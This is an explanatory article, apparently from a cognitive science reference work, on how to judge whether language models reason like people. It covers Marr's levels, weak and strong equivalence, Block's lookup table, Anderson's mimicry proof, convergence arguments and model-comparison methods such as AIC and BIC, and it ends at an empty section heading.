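# Humanlike outputs and humanlike reasoning: how to compare language models with people

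## What it means for a language model to be humanlike

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learned mostly from text that people wrote, and their answers often resemble people's answers. In controlled Turing tests, where a judge decides from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a reason to stop relying on output alone to tell people from machines.

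Researchers give language models the tests that psychologists give to people, such as gambles, logic puzzles and stories about mistaken beliefs, and often report that the results are humanlike. "Humanlike" can mean that a model gets as many questions right as people do, gets the same ones wrong, or goes through the same steps to reach an answer. Most of the useful distinctions come from cognitive science, which studies the mind as a system that processes information. The field has worked on telling these possibilities apart for about seventy years, because nobody can observe a person's thinking directly either.

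### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. There, an operation called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each vector. If "baseball" came earlier in the passage, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token.

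A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. This helps experimenters, who can compare the spread of its answers with the spread in a group of people.

Developers train the network in stages. First, they adjust its billions of numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. Then they train it on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. Reasoning models go through another stage, in which they learn to write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token in the trace requires another forward pass and becomes input for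 later passes, so a longer trace means more computation. The trace may not reflect what actually caused the answer; a trace that does is called faithful.

### Marr's three levels

Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know a language model's hardware, code and training objective completely, but still cannot say what procedure the trained model uses to solve a given problem. A scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr helps identify what they are missing. Marr (1982) argued that understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

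The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes. For instance, it might use Arabic numerals and add from the right with a carry. The choice of representation matters a good deal; multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, although the register runs it on transistors.

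Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, which is the most important part of his account for comparing language models with people. If a shopper and a cash register produce the same total for every bill, they match at the computational level, but that doesn't show how either one calculated the totals.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and sort the methods of cognitive science by level. At the computational level, they start from the training objective. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this is irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, showed this effect when researchers asked it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29.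 At the algorithmic level, psychologists infer hidden steps and representations from reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgements. Ku and colleagues use errors and similarity judgements to study language models too, but do not list reaction times among their methods for AI. At the implementation level, activation patching is a counterpart to recording from neurons. A researcher replaces part of the network's internal activity during a run and checks whether the output changes.

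Marr's scheme fits neural networks imperfectly because, as Ku and colleagues concede, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The same weights carry out the procedure and are the only record of it. Still, the scheme distinguishes a language model's algorithm, in Marr's sense, from its published code. The code specifies matrix multiplications, and the algorithm is the method those multiplications carry out after training, such as a method of counting letters or choosing between gambles.

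### Weak and strong equivalence

Take two programs that put six numbers in ascending order. Selection sort compares the first position with each later position and swaps the two numbers whenever the later one is smaller, so that the smallest number ends up in front. It then repeats this from the second position, the third, and so on. Gnome sort only compares neighbours. It moves from left to right, and when two neighbours are in the wrong order it swaps them and goes back one place. The number of comparisons each program needs depends on the method, and for gnome sort also on the list:

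| Starting list | Selection sort | Gnome sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 2 6 1 5 3 | 15 | 19 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 15 | 30 |

Both programs return 1 2 3 4 5 6 every time. Someone who sees only the starting list and the result could not tell the programs apart, even after trying every possible list. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same process. For example, a laptop running gnome sort and a person following its rules with numbered cards are strongly equivalent.

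The distinction goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968), which Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) discussed in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Dawson's *Mind Body World* (2013) ties weak equivalence to the Turing test and uses the program PARRY to show how little weak equivalence can require. PARRY kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust and adjusted its replies accordingly. In the early 1970s, forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the real patients.

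Dawson describes three kinds of evidence that go beyond weak equivalence, and the sorting programs illustrate each. The first is the relative difficulty of problems. If every comparison takes one second, gnome sort takes six times as long on a reversed list as on a sorted one, while selection sort takes 15 seconds on both. The second is the intermediate state. After five comparisons on 4 2 6 1 5 3, selection sort has reached 1 4 6 2 5 3, with the smallest number in its final place, while gnome sort has reached 2 1 4 6 5 3. The third is errors. If both programs were stopped at that point, they would output different wrong answers.

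The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) that a theory of a mental process must also specify the basic operations it is built from, because two systems can share an algorithm at one level of description but differ at a lower one. For example, a person might compare two numbers at a glance, while a machine compares them digit by digit. Pylyshyn held that the basic operations must contain no further thinking that would itself need explaining, and he called the set of them the functional architecture. On this strict reading, which Dawson shares, strong equivalence requires the same function, algorithm and architecture.

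Nobody knows the human architecture well enough to apply the strict test to a language model. Most comparisons need only the looser version, which requires the model to produce the same outputs as people by the same process, and even that is hard to establish.

### Four claims of increasing strength

In its weakest sense, "humanlike" means that a model gets the same score as people. To show this, a researcher gives the model and a sample of people the same test and compares their average scores. Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) that worked through the same web pages. On 13 of the tasks, the scores did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the scores were equal, but the typical gap on those 13 tasks was small, at under a tenth of a standard deviation.

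A language model and a person can get the same score on a test while getting different questions right. If each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, there may be as few as 40 that both got right and none that both got wrong.

A stronger claim is that the model shows the same pattern of choices and errors as people. Testing it requires comparing answers question by question, including wrong ones, preferably on questions where rival theories of human thinking predict different mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe one such match. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. People's estimates deviate from zero systematically, and GPT-4's deviated in a similar way. The questions should also be new. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 matched adults on published tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but critics replied that the tests had probably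 been in its training data. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 (a 2022 model) matched people on this story. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made a small change to the wording, so that the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn, the model often still attributed the false belief to them.

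The model and the person would be weakly equivalent if their pattern of answers matched on every possible question. Any actual test covers only a sample of questions, and even a complete match would not show whether they reach their answers by the same process.

The claim that a model shows the same process signatures as people goes beyond comparing scores and answers. A process signature is a regularity in behaviour, other than the overall score, that a theory ties to a particular process. Examples include remembering the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and staying with a choice after a win but switching after a loss. Supporting the claim requires measuring the signature in both people and models, and having a reason to think that the process in question produces it. Rmus and colleagues found that agents and people did equally well on CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles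 that websites use to keep out automated visitors, but clicked on the pictures in different sequences.

People and models can also show the same signature. People find a single red shape among green ones about equally fast however many green ones there are, but they slow down with every added item when only a combination of features marks the target. Ku and colleagues report a similar contrast in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Extra items made these models less accurate only when a combination of features marked the target. The effect in people is mainly on speed, though, so the comparison assumes that slower responses in people and lower accuracy in models reflect the same kind of interference.

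A model can share a human signature without sharing the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and causal operations that carry out the process. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Rmus and colleagues, whose "process equivalence" amounts to statistical indistinguishability on the measures a task provides. The experiments by Rmus and colleagues support this point. Training some models directly on the human signatures moved them closer to people, but the advantage mostly vanished on tasks outside the training, where a shared mechanism would presumably have carried over.

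To claim that a model and people use the same mechanism, researchers have to study internal processes as well as behaviour. In a model, they can find a component that seems to hold some piece of information, alter it and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. They then need to find a counterpart in people, which is harder. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a network's layers and attention heads do not correspond neatly to psychological constructs such as working memory.

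Researchers disagree about how much behaviour alone can establish. Dawson presents the classical position that timing, errors and spoken reports can establish a shared algorithm, and that the physical material is irrelevant. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that none of this evidence can decide between rival computational theories unless the states in the theory correspond systematically to states of the brain. The sorting example partly supports the classical position, since timing does distinguish selection sort from gnome sort, but only because the example assumes that each comparison takes one second. For people, the time each step takes has to be established separately.

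### A subject to study or a theory of the mind

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what they use the model for. Some researchers study the model itself, much as they would study a participant in an experiment. In the symposium abstracts *Higher cognition in large language models* (Ichien, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths describes language models as a new kind of intelligent system that cognitive scientists can study through its behaviour, as they have always studied people. This work doesn't require the model to resemble people, and a difference from people is as good a finding as a similarity.

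In the same symposium, Marcel Binz describes a project of the other kind, in which the model serves as a theory of the mind, or at least as raw material for one. His group put the data from more than 130 psychology experiments into text form and trained a language model on the choices people had made. The resulting model, Centaur, was meant to be a general model of human cognition. A theory of the mind has to be right about the process behind people's choices. Shah and colleagues separate explanatory models from behavioural proxies, which reproduce what people do without explaining it. They also ask researchers to state a linking hypothesis, a rule that maps a quantity measured in the model to one measured in people. One common rule equates a word's improbability under the model with the time a reader spends on it. The same model may fit people much worse under a different rule.

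*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) discusses another use, in which the model stands in for human participants, for example to test a questionnaire before people see it. This use may require only a proxy, as long as its answers agree with human data.

### Two senses of alignment

The word "alignment" is ambiguous in this literature. Shah and colleagues use it for systematic correspondence between a model's outputs and measurements of human behaviour. They add a footnote to distinguish this from its use in AI safety, where it means that a system's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions.

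A model can be aligned with what people want without being aligned with how they behave, or the reverse. Ku and colleagues report that language models choosing between gambles became almost perfectly rational when they reasoned step by step. This made them a poor match for people, who are much less rational, but somebody who wants good financial advice would probably prefer the rational model. In a word association task, GPT-4 was asked to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", and it tended to put "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. Psychologists find comparable associations in people, so the model matches people fairly well, but this is not how people want it to behave. When researchers asked GPT-4 outright whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotyping.

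Alignment benchmarks score a model by its agreement with human judgements, choices or values. A high score means that the model's outputs match people's, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence of humanlike reasoning.

### Which human process?

People can do the same task in different ways. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022) describes an experiment in which 3,450 people had to sort a sequence of numbers they could not see, and passed their solutions on over 12 generations. They discovered several known sorting algorithms, most commonly selection sort and gnome sort.

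Suppose half of a group uses a method that always makes 15 comparisons, and the other half uses one that makes 5 on a list already in order and 30 on a reversed list. The group's averages are then 10 for the ordered list and 22.5 for the reversed one, which match no member's counts. A language model that reproduced these averages exactly would not be using the same process as any of the people it was supposed to resemble.

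Shah and colleagues complain that researchers usually test models against average human performance and treat the differences between people as noise. Lin adds that models often fail to reproduce the variety of human responses, and that their preferences on moral questions tend to be more extreme than people's. Researchers could make a better comparison by first grouping people by strategy and then checking which group, if any, the model resembles. They could also check whether repeated runs of the model vary in strategy the way people do, or whether the model uses the same method every time.

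## Why the same behaviour can come from different processes

The argument that matching answers don't establish a shared process has two premises: many different processes can produce the same pattern of inputs and outputs, and any test covers only part of that pattern. If both are true, several processes could have produced a match on the test. Philosophers say that behaviour underdetermines process, meaning that the evidence fits two or more rival accounts equally well.

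Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for seeing a model perform like a person and then explaining its answers with the theory that explains the person's. This ignores that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, describes the reverse mistake, in which people notice that language models talk like humans and conclude that humans think like language models.

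It is easy to find simple cases where different processes give the same answer. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon considered whether two lines in a figure cross. A person can prove that they do from the axioms of geometry, solve a pair of simultaneous equations, or draw the figure and look. But this is a single geometry question, and far fewer processes might be able to match people over a long conversation.

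### Turing's game and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

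Turing considered whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from human thinking. He thought nobody need worry about this if a machine could play the imitation game well, but he did not claim that such a machine would think the way people do.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would do well in the Turing test with almost no processing. A typed conversation of limited length has a finite number of possible transcripts. Suppose programmers write down every transcript in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a transcript that begins with that line and sends the line that follows. When the judge responds, the machine finds a transcript that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster,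 and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Nobody could build the table, even for a much narrower task. In a 100-trial experiment where a participant presses one of two buttons and either gets a reward or doesn't, each trial can go four ways. The table needs an entry for every history that could precede a choice, which comes to about 5.4 × 10^59 entries, or four billion for every atom in the Earth. Block knew that his machine was impractical, but he was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

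A language model with a trillion parameters cannot store a separate answer for each history, so it must have some compact rule that covers many histories at once. The size of the table therefore rules out pure lookup, but it doesn't show which compact rule the model uses.

Two programs could do the 100-trial task. The first stores only the last trial, repeating a choice that paid and switching after one that didn't. The second keeps a running score for the whole session. After each trial it halves the old score, then adds 1 if the trial favoured the left button (left paid, or right didn't) and subtracts 1 if it favoured the right. It presses left whenever the score is above zero. The latest trial always decides, because the halving keeps the combined contribution of all earlier trials (at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on) below 1. If both programs start with the same button, they will make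 the same choice after every possible history, although the second carries a trace of the entire session and the first stores only the last trial.

The example is somewhat contrived, because the two programs would soon behave differently if the second kept 90% of its old score instead of half. After two wins and then a loss on the left, the score would be 0.71, so the second program would stay with left while the forgetful program would switch. Most pairs of processes probably differ in some case like this, but a test may not include the questions on which they differ, which is why the second premise matters.

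Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe an experiment that depends on a question of this kind. Researchers trained language models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The rules differ on "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the nearest noun before the verb is plural but the subject is singular. The models preferred "is", as people do. This type of sentence separated the rules, which more sentences like those in the training text could not have done. A researcher who knows which rival processes to look for can therefore partly overcome the limits of a finite test, although no choice of questions would help with the halving program.

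### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, abstract statements in the same format it uses for the meaning of sentences. Anderson (1978), who had himself defended propositions, argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural data alone could not settle the question. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

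The proof is short. Suppose that a theory has an encoding step E, which turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a step T that transforms the representation, and a step D that turns the result into a response. The response is then D(T(E(S))). Now pick a different kind of representation, and let f be a code that translates the original kind into it, one to one, with f⁻¹ translating back. Build a rival theory from these steps:

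- E\* encodes the stimulus with E and then translates the result with f.
- T\* translates back with f⁻¹, applies T, and translates again with f.
- D\* translates back with f⁻¹ and applies D.

When the rival's steps run in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, leaving D(T(E(S))). The rival therefore gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. The second representation must preserve every distinction that the first one makes. For instance, a code that recorded only a letter's name would lose the letter's tilt, and no later process could recover it.

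Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, which looked like good evidence that they were rotating a mental picture. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty cells, and the process turns the grid by a small angle at each step until it is upright. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of statements about its lines, lengths and angles, and the process changes the stated orientation by the same small angle at each step. With steps of 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in either model. Anderson argued that assuming the list changes gradually, when a program could subtract 120 degrees at once, is no more arbitrary than assuming that a picture turns slowly.

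Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Pylyshyn, also on the propositional side, thought evidence could settle the matter. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) describes two hypothetical theories that predict the same response times. One calculates the times from an equation, and in the other they follow from the number of operations the process performs. Psychologists would prefer the second, and Pylyshyn thought they were right to. He added that a claim about the mind can be true or false even when nobody yet knows how to test it.

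Pylyshyn's reply works well against the mimic in Anderson's proof. That mimic performs two extra translations at every step, so it can match the original's timing only if it happens to run faster by exactly the right amount. The reply is much weaker against the letter example, where the times for both models come from counting steps. The proof shows that a mimic always exists, though not necessarily a plausible one, and the letter example shows that a plausible one sometimes exists.

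Anderson pointed out that many models make different predictions, and that an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents, so he did not conclude that psychologists should give up on theories. Similarly, when a language model matches people on a hard test, the match rules out every process that would have given different answers.

### What other evidence can settle

Response times could distinguish the two button-pressing programs. Suppose the program with the running score takes longer to choose when the score is close to zero. It would then be slower after two rewards and a failure on the left button, when the score is −0.25, than after a single failure on the first trial, when it is −1. The forgetful program would be equally fast in both cases. But as with the sorting programs, the inference depends on how long each step takes, and some competing processes, such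 as serial and parallel search, can produce the same response times.

Limited resources are another constraint, and Anderson thought efficiency might show whether the mind has one format for information or several. He pointed to the programming language INTERLISP, whose designers added arrays and strings to a language that originally had only lists. Lists can hold the same information, but they make some operations on it much slower. Experiments by Cooper suggested that complexity slows people down when they match verbal material but not when they match shapes. A single-format theory could account for this only by supposing that the mind holds back some of its capacity when it deals with words, which Anderson found "outrageously inefficient". Even so, he thought such evidence could show only that there were two formats, not that one of them was pictorial. Comparing a person with a language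 model is harder still, because an operation that takes few resources in a brain may take many on a computer chip, and vice versa.

Researchers can also study how a system learns. Linguists have invented "impossible" languages, with rules that no known human language follows, such as rules based on a word's position in the sentence. If a model learns these as easily as English, it presumably has different learning biases from a child. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that models often do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a key study they co-authored found every impossible variant tested harder to learn than English. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. If that is right,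 failing to learn impossible languages isn't a reliable test of being humanlike. Even if models and people found the same languages easy to learn, they might process sentences differently once they had learned them.

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data, but doubted that any would arrive soon. Psychologists already knew that the left half of the brain does better with words and the right half with spatial material, but he pointed out that both halves could be storing propositions about different things. Neuroscientists now have far more detailed recordings, and can partly predict activity in the brain's language areas from activity inside a language model. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that such correlations can arise because the person and the model received similar tasks and descriptions, even if their computations are different.

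### The case for convergence

Some researchers think this greatly exaggerates how many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, according to what the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. If a task is hard enough, it may have only a few solutions, and any two systems that solve it will resemble each other.

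Futrell and Mahowald argue that people and language models should have something in common internally because both solve a hard problem. They call a problem hard if it imposes many potentially competing constraints at once, and they think such a problem probably has few solutions. Language qualifies because a speaker has to store a vocabulary, cope with new contexts and process everything fast. Sorting a list of numbers is easier, and computer scientists have proposed scores of algorithms for it. Futrell and Mahowald therefore consider selection sort and gnome sort, which produce the same output by different methods, an unrepresentative example.

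Futrell and Mahowald's best evidence that neural networks and brains can develop similar processes comes from vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported neurons in the visual system that respond to edges. AlexNet, a neural network trained to label photographs, developed edge detectors in its early layers although nobody had built them in. Later layers of such networks correspond to later stages of the primate visual system. There is less evidence for language, but Futrell and Mahowald note a similarity between human memory and the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer looks up an earlier noun to choose the form of a verb, which resembles an existing theory of human memory in which cues in the current word retrieve earlier words.

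Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved a version of the principle for neural networks. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from scale. (Neither term is the same as weak or strong equivalence, which concern outputs and processes.) A unit counts as used if the task brings out its nonlinear behaviour and that behaviour affects the next layer. The first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every used unit in the first network has its own match in the second. At least m/d of a layer's units match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task. If the task requires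 at least 80 used units and the layer has 100 units, at least 80% of them match. A second set of theorems shows that when both networks are minimal and the task is hard, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at all the earlier ones.

This limits how different two solutions can be, but it doesn't readily apply to comparisons between language models and people. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs only 80, the guarantee drops to 8%. Developers don't shrink language models to the minimum that a task requires, and Futrell and Mahowald report that networks with plenty of spare capacity often generalise better than restricted ones. The theorems also concern two artificial networks with similar designs, and they assume some alignment between the networks' internal activity, so matching answers would not be enough to apply them.

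Convergence also requires that the two systems face much the same task under much the same constraints, and people and language models differ in several:

| Constraint | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A child hears at most about ten million words a year | Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a child 1.5 million years |
| Memory | Can keep only a handful of items in mind at once | Can draw directly on any earlier token in the text they are given, often many thousands |
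| Parallel computation | Hear speech one word after another and have to keep up | Process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but write one token at a time |

The task may differ too. Capraro points out that people use language as embodied creatures with needs, emotions and social obligations, while a language model learns statistical regularities in text. None of these differences rules out convergence, since image networks also learned from data very unlike an infant's and still developed edge detectors. But a shortage of memory or data might force people into shortcuts that a model doesn't need, so convergence on one part of a task is weak evidence for convergence on the rest.

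### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with 25 commentaries and their reply. Two of the commentaries directly address inferring an algorithm from behaviour.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language is hard in the way vision is, because he thinks it breaks down into very distinct subproblems instead of forming one problem with many competing constraints. He also offers counterexamples to convergence. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Similarly, a program can compute the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) by building up from the start or by repeatedly breaking the problem into smaller ones. For the number 55, the first method takes 9 additions and the simplest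 version of the second takes 88. The Fibonacci example is weak, since Futrell and Mahowald already accept that easy problems have many solutions. The sharks and dolphins are a better case, but their bodies and evolutionary histories gave them different starting points, so they may mainly show how much convergence depends on similar constraints.

Resnik then imagines two aliens who come to Earth, read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in those brains to correspond to human ones, and he calls the intuition that they would the "argument from amazingness". He notes that medical researchers choose animals on firmer grounds. They study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours.

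According to surprisal theory, a word is harder to process the less predictable it is in context. Difficulty is measured as the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 scores 3. Probabilities from language models predict people's reading times fairly well. But in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) caution that the effect of predictability in a language model comes only from probabilistic inference, whereas in people it may have other causes. They also cite findings that the models' probabilities mix up words that are merely related in meaning with words that people expect from the context, and that they don't fully capture how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom.

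Nair and Phillips see a precedent in the 1960s, when psycholinguists tried to explain how hard a sentence is to understand by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. Some of the theory's predictions about which sentences are harder have held up, but it failed as an account of what people do when they understand a sentence, and it is now a standard cautionary tale. Nair and Phillips would like predictability to be one ingredient of the explanation, built into models that specify the steps of comprehension.

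In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may be possible in theory without happening in practice, and that researchers should be explicit about which of Marr's levels a claim concerns. They still expect more convergence than Resnik does. They think psycholinguists have overstated the division of language into subproblems, and cite evidence that people use information about grammar, meaning and context together. They respond to the shark example by imagining dolphin scientists who suddenly get a supply of sharks with easily examined brains. The dolphins would learn a lot about catching prey, including which of their own methods are necessary for it. Language models are worth studying for the same reason, even if Resnik is right that the mechanisms are different.

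## Model comparison and the dispute over Centaur

Behaviour can rule out many possible processes, though it may never single out one, and psychologists have standard methods for choosing among the rest. They write each theory as a process model, a program or set of equations that specifies the steps behind a behaviour, and check how well each model accounts for the same data. Most of these methods date from when models had only a few parameters, and their results are hard to interpret when one of the models is a neural network with billions. Much of the dispute over Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, comes from this difficulty.

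### Fit and flexibility

Suppose that after a practice trial, a person makes 200 choices between two buttons that sometimes give a reward. One theory is that she repeats a choice that earned a reward and switches after one that didn't, apart from occasional lapses. This rule has one parameter, the probability that she follows it on each trial. If she follows it 152 times, the best-fitting value is 0.76. The likelihood of the model, L, is the probability it gives to the choices she made. It is the product of 0.76 for each of the 152 choices that fit the rule and 0.24 for each of the other 48. This number is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, ln L, which is about −110 here. Random guessing would give −138.6.

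A rival theory is that she learns gradually. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard model of learning, keeps an estimated value V for each button. After each trial it moves the value of the chosen button part of the way towards the reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If V was 0.5, α is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.75. A second parameter, β, sets how reliably she picks the better button:

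P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_left − V_right)))

If left is worth 0.75, right is worth 0.5, and β is 2.5, she presses left with probability 65%. Suppose this model reaches ln L = −106 with the best values of α and β.

The learning model fits better, but it has an extra parameter, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, even when they only capture noise. Two common scores correct for this by adding a penalty for each of the k fitted parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. With 200 choices, ln n is about 5.3, so each parameter adds more than twice as much to BIC as to AIC.

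| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | −138.6 | 277.3 | 277.3 |
| One-parameter rule | 1 | −110 | 222.0 | 225.3 |
| Learning model | 2 | −106 | 216.0 | 222.6 |

The learning model does slightly better on both scores. A BIC difference of 2.7 means that the data are roughly four times as probable under the learning model. The two scores can also rank the models differently. If the learning model had reached only −108, it would have won on AIC (220 against 222) and lost on BIC (226.6 against 225.3). AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data, while BIC approximates how probable the data are under the model, averaged over all its possible parameter values. A model that fits well only when its parameters are precisely tuned therefore does worse on BIC.

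A large neural network with perhaps a billion weights and ln L = −100 would predict the choices better than either theory, but it is not obvious what k should be. If researchers had fitted the network to these 200 choices, its BIC would be lower than the learning model's only if k were 4 or less. If they had trained it entirely on other people's choices, k would be 0 for these data and its BIC would be 200, easily the lowest of the three.

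Researchers therefore usually test such models on held-out data. They fit each model to some participants or trials and score it on others, where a model that has only captured noise will do badly. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood per choice. If the figures above came from held-out data, the rule would score 0.55, the learning model 0.53, the network 0.50 and random guessing 0.69. The network would then give a typical choice a probability of 61%, compared with 58% for the rule.

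Held-out data solve the problem of counting parameters, but they don't show what process the network uses. If the network predicts a person's choices better than the learning model, the researcher knows that the choices contain some regularity the learning model misses. She doesn't know what that regularity is, or whether the network tracks the values of the buttons, applies a rule or does something else.

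### Checks on the comparison

A comparison can also pick the wrong model. To find out how often it does, researchers use model recovery: they simulate data from each model, fit all the models to every simulated data set, and count how often the winner is the model that produced the data. Suppose they simulate 100 rule-followers and 100 learners. BIC attributes 95 of the rule-followers to the rule, but it also attributes 40 of the learners to the rule. A real person whose data favour the learning model is then probably a learner, since that result is twelve times as common among learners. A person whose data favour the rule could easily be either. The forgetful program and the halving program from the previous section would fail any such check, because they always make the same choices. (Parameter recovery is a related check on whether fitting a model returns the right parameter values.)

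Researchers can also run a model on its own and see whether it produces the behaviour they want to explain. A model that predicts well may fail this test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that simply repeats the last choice. In a task where pressing the left button is rewarded more often until trial 50, and pressing the right button is rewarded more often after that, a person might press left 53 times and then right 47 times. The model correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But when it makes its own choices, it doesn't reproduce the response to changing rewards that the experiment was about. It never switches or, with some randomness added, switches at moments unrelated to the rewards.

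Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?*, argued that psychologists put far too much trust in good fits. A good fit doesn't show what the theory rules out. If a theory of practice can accommodate people getting faster, getting slower or staying the same, it gains no support when they get faster. A good fit also doesn't show whether the data were precise enough to contradict the theory, or whether any plausible result would have contradicted it. A theory that predicts improvement with practice deserves little credit for being right, because almost everyone expected improvement. Roberts and Pashler wanted researchers to work out the range of results a theory allows, then show that the data fall inside it when they could easily have fallen outside. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

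### Language models and the meaning of "wudsy"

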